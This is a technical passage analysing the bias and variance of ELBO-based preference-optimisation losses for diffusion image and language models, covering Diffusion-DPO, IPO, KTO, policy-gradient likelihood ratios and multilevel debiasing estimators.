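The log-ratio for a path is a sum of *T* terms, one per step, or *T* times their average. The average over timesteps and noise is still inside the log-sigmoid. Because −log σ is convex, moving the average outside cannot lower the loss, by Jensen's inequality. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) moves it in two stages, first for the paths and then for the timestep.

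The loss that the result bounds depends on when forward paths replace the policy's own paths. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) writes the inequality with the policy's own paths still in the formula, so the result bounds ℓ<sub>path</sub>. With forward paths, the result bounds the ELBO-based loss and can lie below both ℓ<sub>path</sub> and the exact DPO loss.

The last step is exact if the forward and reverse steps have the same variance. The divergence between two such Gaussians is proportional to the squared distance between their means, and here that is a weight ω<sub>t</sub> times the squared error of the predicted noise. The score for one draw becomes a difference of four denoising errors:

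$$\hat s_1 = -\beta T\omega_t\Big[\big(e_\theta(y_w) - e_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\big) - \big(e_\theta(y_l) - e_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad e(y) = \|\epsilon - \hat\epsilon(y_t, t)\|^2$$

The Diffusion-DPO loss is the average of −log σ(ŝ<sub>1</sub>) over timesteps and noise. In practice, developers set ω<sub>t</sub> to a constant. This second approximation reweights the ELBO.

Suppose βTω<sub>t</sub> is 2,500, an example value from *Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026). For one draw, the policy's error on the preferred image is 0.1002 and the reference model's is 0.1010. On the rejected image, the policy's error is 0.1205 and the reference model's is 0.1203. The policy's error is 0.0008 lower than the reference model's on the preferred image and 0.0002 higher on the rejected image, so the score is 2,500 × (0.0008 + 0.0002) = 2.5 and the loss is 0.079.

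### How the target depends on the number of draws

As before, *f* is −log σ. Let *L*<sub>n</sub> be the expected plug-in loss when the score is averaged over *n* independent draws, each with its own timestep. *L*<sub>1</sub> is the Diffusion-DPO loss by definition, so one random timestep gives an unbiased estimate of this loss and its gradient, however noisy the score is. Because the loss is now an ordinary average rather than a nested one, a larger batch reduces all of the error in estimating it.

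Taking the average outside the logarithm brings no improvement relative to the ELBO-based loss. The difference *L*<sub>1</sub> − *f*(*s*) is the nonlinearity bias of a single draw, which is at most one eighth of that draw's score variance. A text model trained with one draw per ELBO also minimises an upper bound of this kind, even if its developers call the loss something else.

Between one draw and infinitely many, the expected loss falls steadily. To prove this, take *n* + 1 independent one-draw scores and leave out each in turn. This gives *n* + 1 averages of *n* scores each, and the mean of these averages is the average of all *n* + 1 scores. Writing s̄<sub>(−j)</sub> for the average without score *j*, convexity gives

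$$f\left(\bar s_{n+1}\right) = f\left(\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{j=1}^{n+1}\bar s_{(-j)}\right) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{j=1}^{n+1} f\left(\bar s_{(-j)}\right)$$

Each s̄<sub>(−j)</sub> has the same distribution as an ordinary average of *n* scores, so taking expected values on both sides gives *L*<sub>n+1</sub> ≤ *L*<sub>n</sub>. The two are equal only if the score is the same for every draw. Since *L*<sub>n</sub> exceeds *f*(*s*) by at most Var(ŝ<sub>1</sub>)/(8*n*), the sequence converges to the ELBO-based loss:

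$$L_1 \;\ge\; L_2 \;\ge\; L_3 \;\ge\; \dots \;\to\; f(s)$$

Changing the number of draws changes the gradient as well as the loss. For example, suppose a model has two timesteps, and the one-draw score for a pair is 4 at the first and −2 at the second, regardless of the noise. The preference score is the mean of the two, 1. Suppose also that an update raises the first score by 3 for every 1 it lowers the second. The last column shows how fast this update changes the expected loss.

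| Draws | Expected loss | Slope along the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Diffusion-DPO) | 1.073 | +0.413 |
| 2 | 0.693 | +0.072 |
| 4 | 0.515 | −0.087 |
| 8 | 0.418 | −0.174 |
| Unlimited (ELBO-based loss) | 0.313 | −0.269 |

Gradient descent moves in the direction of this update with four or eight draws, but in the opposite direction with one or two. The ELBO-based loss gives both timesteps the same weight, σ(−1) = 0.27, because it depends only on the mean score. Diffusion-DPO gives them weights of 0.02 and 0.88, so further gains at the first timestep barely affect the loss, and most of the weight falls on the second, where the model still ranks the pair wrongly.

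If a policy minimises the ELBO-based loss and gives each pair a score that does not vary between draws, it also minimises the upper bound, because the two are equal at that policy. A real network is unlikely to meet both conditions for hundreds of thousands of pairs.

Separately, requiring a correct ranking at every timestep may not be sensible. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that Diffusion-DPO applies the preference between finished images to all the intermediate ones. If people chose an image for its fine texture, there may be no reason to prefer its heavily noised version.

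### What the two models and the two images share

Diffusion-DPO evaluates the policy and the reference model on the same noisy image, so the two share their draws. The algorithm Li, Xu and colleagues give for their own variant does this explicitly, adding noise to each image once and passing the result to both networks. The technique that VRPO calls antithetic sampling was therefore already standard in image models.

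The two images in a pair share a timestep, but sources differ on whether they share the noise. Kim, Lyu and colleagues write the loss with a separate noise sample for each image. According to *Di3PO* (2026), standard implementations use the same noise for both to reduce variance. One maintained implementation, documented in VeRL-Omni's *Diffusion-DPO* (2026), draws one noise tensor and one timestep per pair and uses them for both images.

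*Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization* attributes the shared noise to the original Diffusion-DPO paper. Its own experiments used independent noise, which performed slightly better, though it gives no figures for the difference.

For the ELBO-based loss, this choice would affect only the variance of the estimate. For Diffusion-DPO, it also changes the target, because *L*<sub>1</sub> depends on how the one-draw score varies. Suppose the true score is 0 and the noise moves each image's contribution to the score up or down by 1 with equal probability. If the noise is independent, the score has a variance of 2 and *L*<sub>1</sub> is 0.910. If shared noise moves both contributions in the same direction, they cancel, so the variance is 0 and *L*<sub>1</sub> is 0.693. If it moves them in opposite directions, the variance is 4 and *L*<sub>1</sub> is 1.127. All three values are valid upper bounds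 on the same ELBO-based loss.

Shared noise should help most when the two images are nearly identical, because their denoising errors then rise and fall together. *Di3PO* constructs pairs with few visual differences, but it does so to concentrate the training signal on the feature that needs improvement.

### Uneven timesteps

With a constant weight, some timesteps produce much larger scores than others. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2025) divided the timesteps into ten intervals and measured the change in denoising error relative to the reference model on 500 image pairs for each. The changes were smallest at the start of denoising, where the images are mostly noise. This is plausible because a network can recover the noise almost directly from such an image, so the two models' errors can differ only slightly.

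To compensate, Kang and colleagues sample the noisy timesteps more often and multiply the scores there by a larger weight. They cap this weight because it also controls how far the policy may move from the reference model. They report that changing the sampling was not enough by itself.

Their full method also updates the reference model during training. Applied to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and judged by five automatic scorers, it had an average win rate over the original model of 78.8% on one set of prompts and 78.2% on another, compared with 69.4% and 64.9% for plain Diffusion-DPO. These figures do not separate the effect of the timesteps from that of updating the reference model. Plain Diffusion-DPO was a weak baseline here, since simple fine-tuning on the preferred images reached 76.8% and 72.3%.

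A larger weight inside the log-sigmoid changes the score itself, and sampling a timestep more often changes how much it counts in the outer average, so neither change corrects estimation error. If the aim were only to reduce noise, the estimator would have to compensate for the uneven sampling with a factor of 1/(*Tp*<sub>t</sub>), where *p*<sub>t</sub> is the probability of choosing timestep *t*. This factor goes outside the log-sigmoid when the target is the Diffusion-DPO loss, but inside it, multiplying the score, when the target is the ELBO-based loss.

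Other groups have also moved weight towards noisier images. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization* multiplies the denoising errors by a sigmoid weight that is close to zero for nearly clean images. (The printed definition has the opposite sign, but the explanation beneath it and the version for flow-matching models agree on this reading.)

Flow-matching models mix a clean image *y*<sub>0</sub> with noise ε as (1 − *t*)*y*<sub>0</sub> + *t*ε, with *t* between 0 and 1, and predict a velocity, the difference between the noise and the clean image. For these models, *ColorFLUX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loss with the weight β(1 − *t*)² and cites earlier work in which a constant β gave better results. The squared error in the noise is (1 − *t*)² times the squared error in the velocity, so the weight β(1 − *t*)² on the velocity error matches the constant weight of ordinary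 Diffusion-DPO. A constant β on the velocity error gives an image at *t* = 0.9 a hundred times as much weight as β(1 − *t*)² does.

All these changes move the objective away from the ELBO. The ELBO weights each timestep by how fast the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio falls there, which in the usual schedules is fastest over the first few timesteps, where the image is almost clean. Even the constant weight gives those timesteps less influence than the ELBO would. A closer approximation to the likelihood may therefore not produce a better image model, since small errors in nearly clean images affect the likelihood far more than they affect what people see.

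### Training collapse

The clearest report of instability comes from video models. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO*, compared each reverse step with the forward step that replaces it in Diffusion-DPO, using the ratio of their probabilities:

$$w(t) = \frac{p_\theta(y_{t-1}\mid y_t)}{q(y_{t-1}\mid y_t, y_0)}$$

The ratio was low at small *t* and settled near 1 between timesteps 500 and 600. The probabilities of preferred and rejected samples fluctuated between timesteps 0 and 100, and often both fell. They separated clearly between 500 and 600. Between 900 and 1,000, both rose but stayed close together.

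Yang and colleagues call the small timesteps "early" and describe them as close to pure noise. But their forward process starts from the clean image at *t* = 0, which suggests that small timesteps are nearly clean. The pattern in *w*(*t*) fits this too, because the forward step is very narrow near the clean image, so a small prediction error moves the ratio far from 1. Kang and colleagues use "early" for the opposite end, the start of denoising. Both papers therefore shift training away from nearly clean images, and they seem to disagree about early timesteps only because they use the word differently.

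DPO-C&M, the simpler of the two remedies in *SDPO*, multiplies the loss by a clipped version of *w*(*t*) and masks unreliable timesteps. The fuller method puts the clipped ratio inside the log-sigmoid, where it scales the score. Yang et al. (2026), in *SIPO*, give that method its current name and report scores on VBench, a benchmark for generated video. The last three columns show how far each method moved the score from its starting value:

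| Model | Starting score | Diffusion-DPO | DPO-C&M | SIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B, 500 steps | 80.91 | +0.25 | +0.46 | +0.62 |
| CogVideoX-2B, 1,000 steps | 80.91 | −13.63 | +0.55 | +0.77 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 81.91 | +0.11 | +0.26 | +0.37 |
| WanX-1.3B | 84.26 | +0.15 | +0.28 | +0.52 |

Apart from the collapse at 1,000 steps, the methods differ by less than half a point. Ratios below 0.9 occur mainly at timesteps 0 to 63, about 6% of the range, so a small share of the timesteps may cause most of the damage.

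The results do not show how these timesteps harm training. Their gradients could be noisy, the forward steps could approximate the reverse steps poorly there, or the policy could be learning something harmful that it would also learn from more precise estimates. The ratio *w*(*t*) does not correct for replacing reverse paths with forward ones. That would require a ratio for the whole path, which depends on the intractable likelihood of the image.

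Two training runs, each using eight times the computation, could separate noise from the other causes. One would use eight times as many pairs per step, with one timestep each, which would reduce the noise and keep the Diffusion-DPO target. The other would average eight timesteps inside the log-sigmoid, which would reduce the noise but also move the target towards the ELBO-based loss. If training collapsed in both runs, neither noise nor the upper bound would be a likely cause.

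*Inversion-DPO* (2025) tests the replacement of reverse paths more directly. It runs a deterministic sampler backwards from each image to recover an approximate denoising path, and trains on that path instead of random forward noise. On three automatic measures, it scored only 0.3% to 1.0% higher than a Diffusion-DPO model. A second Diffusion-DPO entry in the same comparison was 5% to 7% behind, so the benefit depends heavily on the baseline. In a user study, 73% of choices between the two methods favoured Inversion-DPO.

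Kim, Lyu and colleagues use the forward process to make noisy images but take the training targets from two models, one representing preferred behaviour and the other rejected. They report that these targets work better than those from the forward process. The change also gives the policy new information at each timestep, so the improvement does not measure the approximation error alone.

### Large β and volatile weights

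Li, Xu and colleagues trace part of the instability to the size of β. With an effective value of 2,500, a change of 0.001 in the difference of denoising errors moves the score by 2.5. If one draw gives a score of 2.5 and the next gives −2.5, the pair's weight rises from 0.08 to 0.92. This factor also multiplies the whole gradient, so existing methods need gradient clipping and learning rates as low as 10<sup>−8</sup> to remain stable. The SIPO experiments used a learning rate of 10<sup>−5</sup>, which may have contributed to the collapse of their baseline, although the right rate depends on the model and β.

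These jumps in weight are partly an estimation problem. Averaging more timesteps inside the log-sigmoid would smooth them, whereas larger batches would average the gradients but leave each pair's weight just as volatile. Li, Xu and colleagues change the loss instead. They remove the outer factor, replace the sigmoid weight with 0.5 − 0.2ŝ, clipped between a small constant and 1, and slowly update the reference model towards the policy.

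They describe the linear weight as more sustained than the sigmoid, but it reaches its lower limit by a score of 2.5, where the sigmoid still gives 0.08. Any persistence must come either from that limit, which keeps a small update going after the policy has separated a pair, or from the moving reference, which pulls the scores back towards zero.

### Faults that more draws would not remove

The loss depends only on differences between errors, so it can fall while the model gets worse at denoising both images. Suppose the reference model's error is 0.10 on each image, and training raises the policy's error to 0.11 on the preferred image and 0.14 on the rejected one. With an effective β of 100, the score is 3 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.049. This could happen at every timestep, even with unlimited draws. Rejected text responses have a similar problem, since their ELBO can fall without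 limit.

*PrefPI* (2026) reports this failure in a version of Diffusion-DPO that generates new samples as it trains. It limits how much the rejected sample's error can contribute to the loss and penalises increases beyond that limit. Together with changes to how training stores and pairs samples, this made the baseline much more stable. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) found that training too strongly against the rejected image can also increase the preferred image's loss. It adjusts each update so that, to first order, this loss does not rise.

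Overfitting appears even in a very small model. In *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026) trained a three-layer network on points from eight clusters in a plane, with half the clusters labelled as preferred. Diffusion-DPO moved the model away from the ideal distribution, and with long training the output collapsed onto part of that distribution. Their remedy is to stop fine-tuning early and then, at generation time, amplify the difference between the predictions of the fine-tuned and original models. They did not vary the number of draws in this experiment, so estimation noise may have contributed, but the remedy leaves the loss and its estimator unchanged.

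## Other objectives and estimators without bias

The nonlinearity bias in DPO comes from the curvature of the log-sigmoid, so a loss with a different shape produces a different error from the same noisy ELBOs. Some alternative losses have a bias that is easy to remove, while others amplify the noise far more than DPO does.

### Squared losses

The simplest case is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed as an alternative to DPO. Its loss is the squared distance between the score and a fixed target *c*. With estimated ELBOs, the expected loss is

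$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat s-c)^2\big] = (s-c)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat s)$$

In IPO, the bias equals the score variance, whatever the distribution of the noise. In DPO, it is at most one eighth of the variance, and when the noise is small, it shrinks as the policy separates a pair. IPO penalises score variance in full even on pairs that have reached the target.

A square is a product of two identical factors, so two independent estimates of the score remove the bias. If ŝ<sub>1</sub> and ŝ<sub>2</sub> come from separate sets of draws, the expected product is the product of the expected values:

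$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat s_1-c)(\hat s_2-c)\big] = (s-c)^2$$

Suppose the true score is 0.5, the target is 1.5, and noise moves each estimate up or down by 0.8 with equal probability. The exact squared loss is 1. Squaring the error of a single estimate gives 3.24 or 0.04, which average 1.64. Multiplying the errors of two independent estimates gives 3.24, 0.36, 0.36 or 0.04, which average 1. The gradient of the product is also unbiased.

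Splitting the draws into two halves adds little variance when the noise is small. Let *V* be the score variance when one estimate uses the whole budget. With normal noise, the squared loss then has a variance of 4(*s* − *c*)²*V* + 2*V*². The estimate from each half has a variance of 2*V*, and the product of their differences from *c* has a variance of 4(*s* − *c*)²*V* + 4*V*². Averaging the products over all pairs of different draws reduces the last term, to 2.3*V*² with eight draws.

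ESPO, the reinforcement-learning method in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, contains a squared term of this kind. To keep the policy near the reference model, it adds a penalty of half the squared difference between their ELBOs. The paper justifies this penalty partly because its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. That is true with exact log-likelihoods, but with estimated ELBOs the penalty is too high on average by half the variance of the estimated difference. The paper's formula for compute implies that ESPO uses two pairs of complementary masks per response. Multiplying the difference estimated from one pair by the difference estimated from the other would therefore remove this bias without extra network passes.

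A more common penalty contains the exponential of the ELBO difference, which makes it much more sensitive to noise. If the true difference is 0 and the noise is normal with variance 9, the squared penalty averages 4.5 and the exponential one averages 89. In ESPO's tests on Sudoku, training with the exponential penalty stalled at a low reward, while training with the squared penalty was stable. Training with a third option, the plain difference, collapsed, though not necessarily because of noise. The expected gradient of that penalty is zero even with exact likelihoods, so on average it does not keep the policy close to the reference policy.

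### Feedback on single responses

Preference pairs are scarcer than simple approval or disapproval of one response. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a loss for such feedback, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation. It compares *r*, the response's log-likelihood under the policy minus that under the reference model, with a reference point *z*<sub>0</sub>:

$$\ell_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(r-z_0)\big)\big] & \text{desirable response}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r)\big)\big] & \text{undesirable response}\end{cases}$$

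The factors λ<sub>D</sub> and λ<sub>U</sub> weight the two kinds of feedback. The reference point is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, which is the average of *r* over the policy's own responses.

Jindal, Sang and colleagues adapted this loss to diffusion models in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*. Their method, ELBO-KTO, replaces *r* with the estimated ELBO difference r̂, and the reference point with the average of r̂ over a batch of *m* responses:

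$$\hat L = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \lambda_i\Big[1-\sigma\big(\beta a_i(\hat r_i-\hat b)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat b=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \hat r_j$$

Here *a*<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a desirable response and −1 for an undesirable one. The gradient ignores the dependence of b̂ on the policy.

Each term of the KTO loss needs two ELBOs instead of DPO's four, so its score has half the variance if β and the noise per ELBO are the same. The bias can have either sign because the loss follows the same curve as the weight in DPO's gradient. Small noise therefore makes the loss too high for responses on the correct side of the baseline and too low for the others, and the two errors partly cancel in a batch.

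In DPO, very large noise pushes the average weight of every pair towards 0.5, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin are no longer down-weighted. In KTO, it slows training instead, because the gradient of the loss is proportional to the slope of the sigmoid, which approaches zero for large positive and large negative inputs. In the LLaDA ablation without shared draws, each four-draw ELBO had a standard deviation of about 117 nats. With β = 0.1 and normal noise of that size in each ELBO, the average slope for a response at the baseline would fall from 0.25 to 0.024.

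### The four bounds and the batch mean

Jindal and colleagues derive bounds on the bias and variance of both the loss and the gradient. Let Ψ be the variance of r̂<sub>i</sub> − b̂ over draws, averaged over the batch, and *v* the average variance of the gradient of r̂<sub>i</sub>. With λ = 1, the bounds for one batch are:

| Quantity | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Bias of the loss | (β/4)√Ψ |
| Variance of the loss | (β²/16)Ψ |
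| Size of the gradient bias | 0.096β²*G*√Ψ + (β/4)√*v* |
| Variance of the gradient | (*u* + 0.096β²*H*√Ψ)² |

*G* is an upper bound on the length of the exact gradient of *r*, *H* is the root-mean-square length of the estimated gradient, and *u* is the standard deviation the batch gradient would have with exact weights.

The first bound, like VRPO's, uses only the slope of the loss, so it shrinks more slowly than the actual bias as the number of draws grows. Jindal and colleagues also prove a limit on the curvature, but they use it only for the gradient. Applied to the loss, it limits the bias to 0.048β²Ψ. The LLaDA ablation with eight shared draws implies a variance of about 12.5 for r̂. At that variance, with β = 0.1 and a batch of eight, the published bound is 0.083 and the curvature bound is 0.005.

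The bound on the loss variance does not shrink as the batch grows, because its proof allows the errors of different responses to be perfectly correlated. If every response has its own draws, the true variance falls roughly as 1/*m*. The last bound adds two standard deviations before squaring, which accounts for the cross term and so avoids the gap in VRPO's proof.

Jindal and colleagues also prove that the batch mean minimises Ψ among all baselines that are the same for every response in the batch. For any other baseline *b*, one can write

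$$\hat r_i - b = (\hat r_i-\hat b) - (b-\hat b)$$

The first part sums to zero over the batch, so its covariance with the second part averages to zero. The average variance is therefore Ψ + Var(*b* − b̂), which is at least Ψ. Adding a fixed constant to the batch mean gives the same minimum.

This optimality makes little difference when responses have independent draws. Compared with a fixed baseline, the batch mean multiplies the variance by (*m* − 1)/*m*, which reduces it by 12.5% for the batches of eight used in the experiments. Yet adding the baseline raised the win rate by 5.3 to 9.3 points across three settings. Centring probably helps less by reducing variance than by moving the scores to the steep part of the sigmoid, where examples still influence training.

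For the same reason, the paper is misleading when it calls the batch mean a standard control variate. A control variate reduces noise without changing the expected result. The batch mean is inside the sigmoid, so it changes how much each response counts and therefore changes the objective.

### What the KL baseline did

The original reference point is also an estimate. Sampling from the policy is slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues pair each prompt with the response to another prompt, average the log-likelihood ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. They avoid pairing prompts with their own responses because people often chose those responses as especially good or bad examples, which makes their ratios unrepresentatively large. ELBO-KTO does average over each prompt's own responses.

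The baseline therefore depends on the mix of labels in the batch. Suppose *r* is 20 for every desirable response and −20 for every undesirable one, with β = 0.1. In a balanced batch, the mean is 0 and the sigmoid's slope is 0.105 for every response. In a batch of seven desirable responses and one undesirable response, the mean is 15. The slope rises to 0.235 for the desirable responses and falls to 0.028 for the undesirable one.

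Using the batch mean as the reference point also allows desirable responses to become less likely, which is a fault of DPO too. Suppose training lowers *r* to −10 for desirable responses and −30 for undesirable ones. In a balanced batch, the average ELBO-KTO loss is 0.269, the same as if the values were 10 and −10. The original reference point cannot be negative. If it is 0, the average loss is 0.389 in the first case and 0.269 in the second, so the original loss is lower for the policy that raises the likelihood of desirable responses.

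Nobody seems to have measured how much these changes hurt a diffusion model's performance. Jindal and colleagues compare the batch mean only with using no baseline. In an autoregressive model, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that removing the reference point lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and by 4.0 points on GSM8K.

The mismatched-pair method need not require a prohibitive amount of computation, although Jindal and colleagues say that Monte Carlo estimation of the KL term does. The method would add one policy forward pass without a gradient for each draw. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, as is usually assumed, this would increase policy computation by a third. The extra reference passes could run before training if the pairings were fixed in advance.

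With GPT-4o mini as the judge and ties counted as half, ELBO-KTO's responses beat those of its starting model, LLaDA 8B Instruct, in 65.9% of comparisons on kto-mix-14k and 62.3% on UltraFeedback-Binary. LLaDA 1.5 scored 57.2% and 60.3% on the same prompts, but it was trained on different data, while ELBO-KTO was trained on the matching training sets. There was no DPO model trained on the same responses, so these figures do not show which loss handles noisy ELBOs better.

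For images, *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) applies the same idea in a method called Diffusion-KTO. The paper describes the original reference point as the KL divergence averaged over all prompts in the dataset. Diffusion-DPO obtains an upper bound by moving the average over timesteps outside a convex function. The KTO curve is convex on one side and concave on the other, so the same step may raise or lower the loss.

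### Exponentiated ELBO differences

Zhu and colleagues state that their analysis of VRPO becomes simpler for policy-gradient methods, reinforcement-learning algorithms that raise or lower a response's log-likelihood according to its reward. This is true of the basic method, which multiplies the gradient of the log-likelihood by the advantage *A*, a measure of how much better the response did than average. The update is linear in the ELBO, so sampling noise causes no nonlinearity bias.

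Most current methods reuse each set of generated responses for several updates, and correct for the change in the policy by multiplying each advantage by the ratio of current to old likelihood. With ELBOs, this ratio is the exponential of an estimated difference D̂. If the noise is normal with variance *V*, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\hat D}\big] = e^{D}\,e^{V/2}$$

The average ratio is too high by a factor of 1.65 at *V* = 1, 7.4 at *V* = 4 and 90 at *V* = 9. VRPO's theorem relies on a loss with bounded slope, but the slope of the exponential is unbounded. With heavy-tailed noise, the average ratio can be infinite even when the variance is finite, so no bound based on the variance alone is possible. These methods are therefore harder to analyse, except at the first update, when the current and old policies are identical and shared draws make the ratio exactly 1.

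Many algorithms clip the ratio, which limits the problem on only one side. With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, responses with a positive advantage contribute no gradient when their ratio is above 1.2. Responses with a negative advantage contribute none when their ratio is below 0.8, but their ratio has no upper limit. If the true ratio is 1 and the noise is normal with *V* = 1, the average weight on the gradient falls from 1 to 0.34 for responses with a positive advantage and rises to 1.47 for those with a negative advantage. Noise alone then makes training lower the likelihood of negative-advantage responses much more strongly than it raises the likelihood of positive-advantage ones, and the ELBO is a less reliable guide to the likelihood for the negative-advantage responses.

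### Taming the ratio

ESPO reports that the raw ratio is "practically unusable" because ELBO differences grow with the length of the response. It therefore divides the difference by the number of tokens *L* before exponentiating. For a response of 256 tokens, this divides the noise variance by 65,536 and nearly eliminates the inflation. But it also changes the target from the ratio to its *L*th root. A response that has become 7.4 times as likely gets a ratio of 1.008, so the correction for the change in policy almost disappears.

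A different remedy comes from Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-Guided Policy Optimization for Memory-efficient RL of Diffusion Large Language Models*. Their starting point was memory. The gradient of an exponentiated average normally requires the intermediate results of every draw at once, which limited them to two or four draws on their hardware. Boundary-Guided Policy Optimization (BGPO) replaces the objective with a lower bound that is a sum of separate terms, one per draw. Let *d*<sub>j</sub> be the difference between the current and old policies for draw *j*. The bound uses two inequalities:

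$$e^{\bar d}A \;\ge\; \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n(1+d_j)\,A \quad (A\ge 0), \qquad\quad e^{\bar d}A \;\ge\; \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n e^{d_j}A \quad (A<0)$$

The first follows because the exponential lies above its tangent at zero. The second follows from Jensen's inequality, which changes direction when multiplied by the negative advantage. At the first update every *d*<sub>j</sub> is zero, and the bound has the same value and gradient as the original objective. With the bound, training can process one draw at a time, so BGPO used 16 draws on most tasks and 32 on Sudoku.

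After the first update, the expression for good responses is linear and has no nonlinearity bias. For poor responses, the method averages after taking the exponential, as Diffusion-DPO averages after taking the log-sigmoid, so more draws do not reduce the inflation from noise. The following table compares the methods for a 256-token response. The noisy case uses four draws, each with a variance of 4, so their average has a variance of 1.

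| Quantity in place of the ratio | True difference 0, with noise | True difference 2, no noise |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ratio | 1.00 | 7.39 |
| Plug-in ratio | 1.65 | 7.39 |
| ESPO | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| BGPO, positive advantage | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| BGPO, negative advantage | 7.39 | 7.39 |

BGPO's main results come from training with a single update per set of responses, where the bound and the plug-in ratio have identical gradients. As expected, the two methods performed similarly with four draws each. Both scored 44.1% on MATH500, and on GSM8K BGPO scored 83.0% and the plug-in method 83.3%. Using 16 draws raised BGPO's scores to 45.7% and 84.3%, so the improvement comes from the extra draws rather than the bound.

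Lin, Zhang and colleagues also report that the bias of the gradient falls as the number of draws grows. They compared repeated gradients with one computed from 256 draws, apparently also at the first update. At that update the gradient is linear in the draws, so it has no bias relative to the ELBO-based objective. They probably measured noise that remained after averaging eight repetitions. The gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood does not shrink with more draws, although they suggest that it does.

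Another solution to the memory problem keeps the original objective. The gradient of the exponential is the ratio times the gradient of the average difference. One can therefore compute the ratio from all draws without storing intermediate results, then repeat the draws one at a time and add up their gradients, using the ratio as a fixed weight. This requires one extra forward pass per draw. The same procedure works for DPO, where the weight is σ(−ŝ), so memory need not limit the number of draws there either.

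Extra draws slow training less in reinforcement learning than in DPO because reinforcement learning spends most of its time generating responses. In ESPO's coding experiments, going from one draw to four increased training time by 61%, whereas VRPO's training time grows almost in proportion to the number of draws. Additional draws clearly sped up learning on Sudoku but made little difference on Countdown. *LLaDA2.1* (2026) reduces the overhead further by computing the ELBO contributions of many text blocks in a single network pass.

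*Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Choi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of estimating the likelihood for image models. One adds up the log-probabilities of the denoising steps that produced the image, which requires a random sampler and a record of the whole path. The other computes an ELBO from the finished image and works with any sampler. The ELBO made training faster and more stable, and the choice of estimator mattered more than the choice of objective. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, their method raised the score on GenEval, a test of how well images match their prompts, from 0.24 to 0.95 in 90 GPU hours. An earlier method based on recorded paths took 4.6 times as long.

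These results support the ELBO as a practical choice, but the likelihood ratio is still inflated. Choi, Zhu and colleagues' basic objective drops clipping and keeps this ratio as a weight, so noise inflates the weight as soon as the policy has moved. They also tried weighting the denoising error in ways that depart from the ELBO, including a constant weight. An estimator that trains well is therefore not necessarily the one closest to the true likelihood.

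### Removing the log-sigmoid bias with a random number of draws

Multiplying independent estimates gives an unbiased estimate of a squared loss because a square is a polynomial. The log-sigmoid is not a polynomial, so no fixed number of draws gives an unbiased estimate of it for every kind of noise, but a random number of draws can.

*SUMO* (Luo, Beatson and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to estimate log-likelihoods. Averaging probabilities over *k* samples before taking the logarithm gives a lower bound that rises towards the log-likelihood as *k* grows. The log-likelihood therefore equals the first bound plus an infinite series of increases. SUMO stops the series at a random point and divides each increase by the probability of reaching it. An increase reached a tenth of the time counts ten times as much when it appears, so the estimate is correct on average.

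Removing the bias increases the variance, and Luo and colleagues could not prove that the variance of their estimator, SUMO, is finite. Any stopping rule for which they could prove it would take infinite computation on average. They chose a rule that needs about five terms on average, and in some experiments they clipped very large gradients, which brings back a little bias. On images of handwritten digits, SUMO gave an average negative log-likelihood of 85.09, compared with 85.28 for the ordinary lower bound with the same amount of computation. The difference was much larger when the training objective was to lower the log-likelihood. The ordinary bound then drifted towards minus infinity unless it used many samples, while SUMO converged. The same divergence could occur for rejected responses in DPO.

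Applying SUMO directly to the likelihood of a masked diffusion model would remove the bound gap, but each sample would be a complete generation order. One estimate for a 256-token response would take more than 1,000 network passes on average.

Removing only the nonlinearity bias is much cheaper. As the previous section showed, the expected plug-in loss *L*<sub>n</sub> falls towards the ELBO-based loss as *n* grows, so the differences between successive budgets form a suitable series. A multilevel version doubles the number of draws at each level:

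1. Choose a level *K* at random, where level *k* has probability *p*<sub>k</sub>.
2. Take 2<sup>K</sup> draws for the pair and average the one-draw scores in two halves, giving *a* and *b*.
3. Compute the correction Δ = *f*((*a* + *b*)/2) − [*f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*)]/2, where *f* is −log σ.
4. Add Δ/*p*<sub>K</sub> to the loss from one separate draw.

At level *k*, the average correction is the expected loss with 2<sup>k</sup> draws minus that with half as many. Adding up all levels gives

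$$L_1 + \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\big(L_{2^k}-L_{2^{k-1}}\big) = f(s)$$

Suppose the true score is 0 and each draw gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. The expected loss is 0.813 with one draw, 0.753 with two and 0.724 with four, and it approaches 0.693 as the number of draws grows. The first two corrections are therefore −0.060 and −0.030 on average, and each later one is roughly half the one before.

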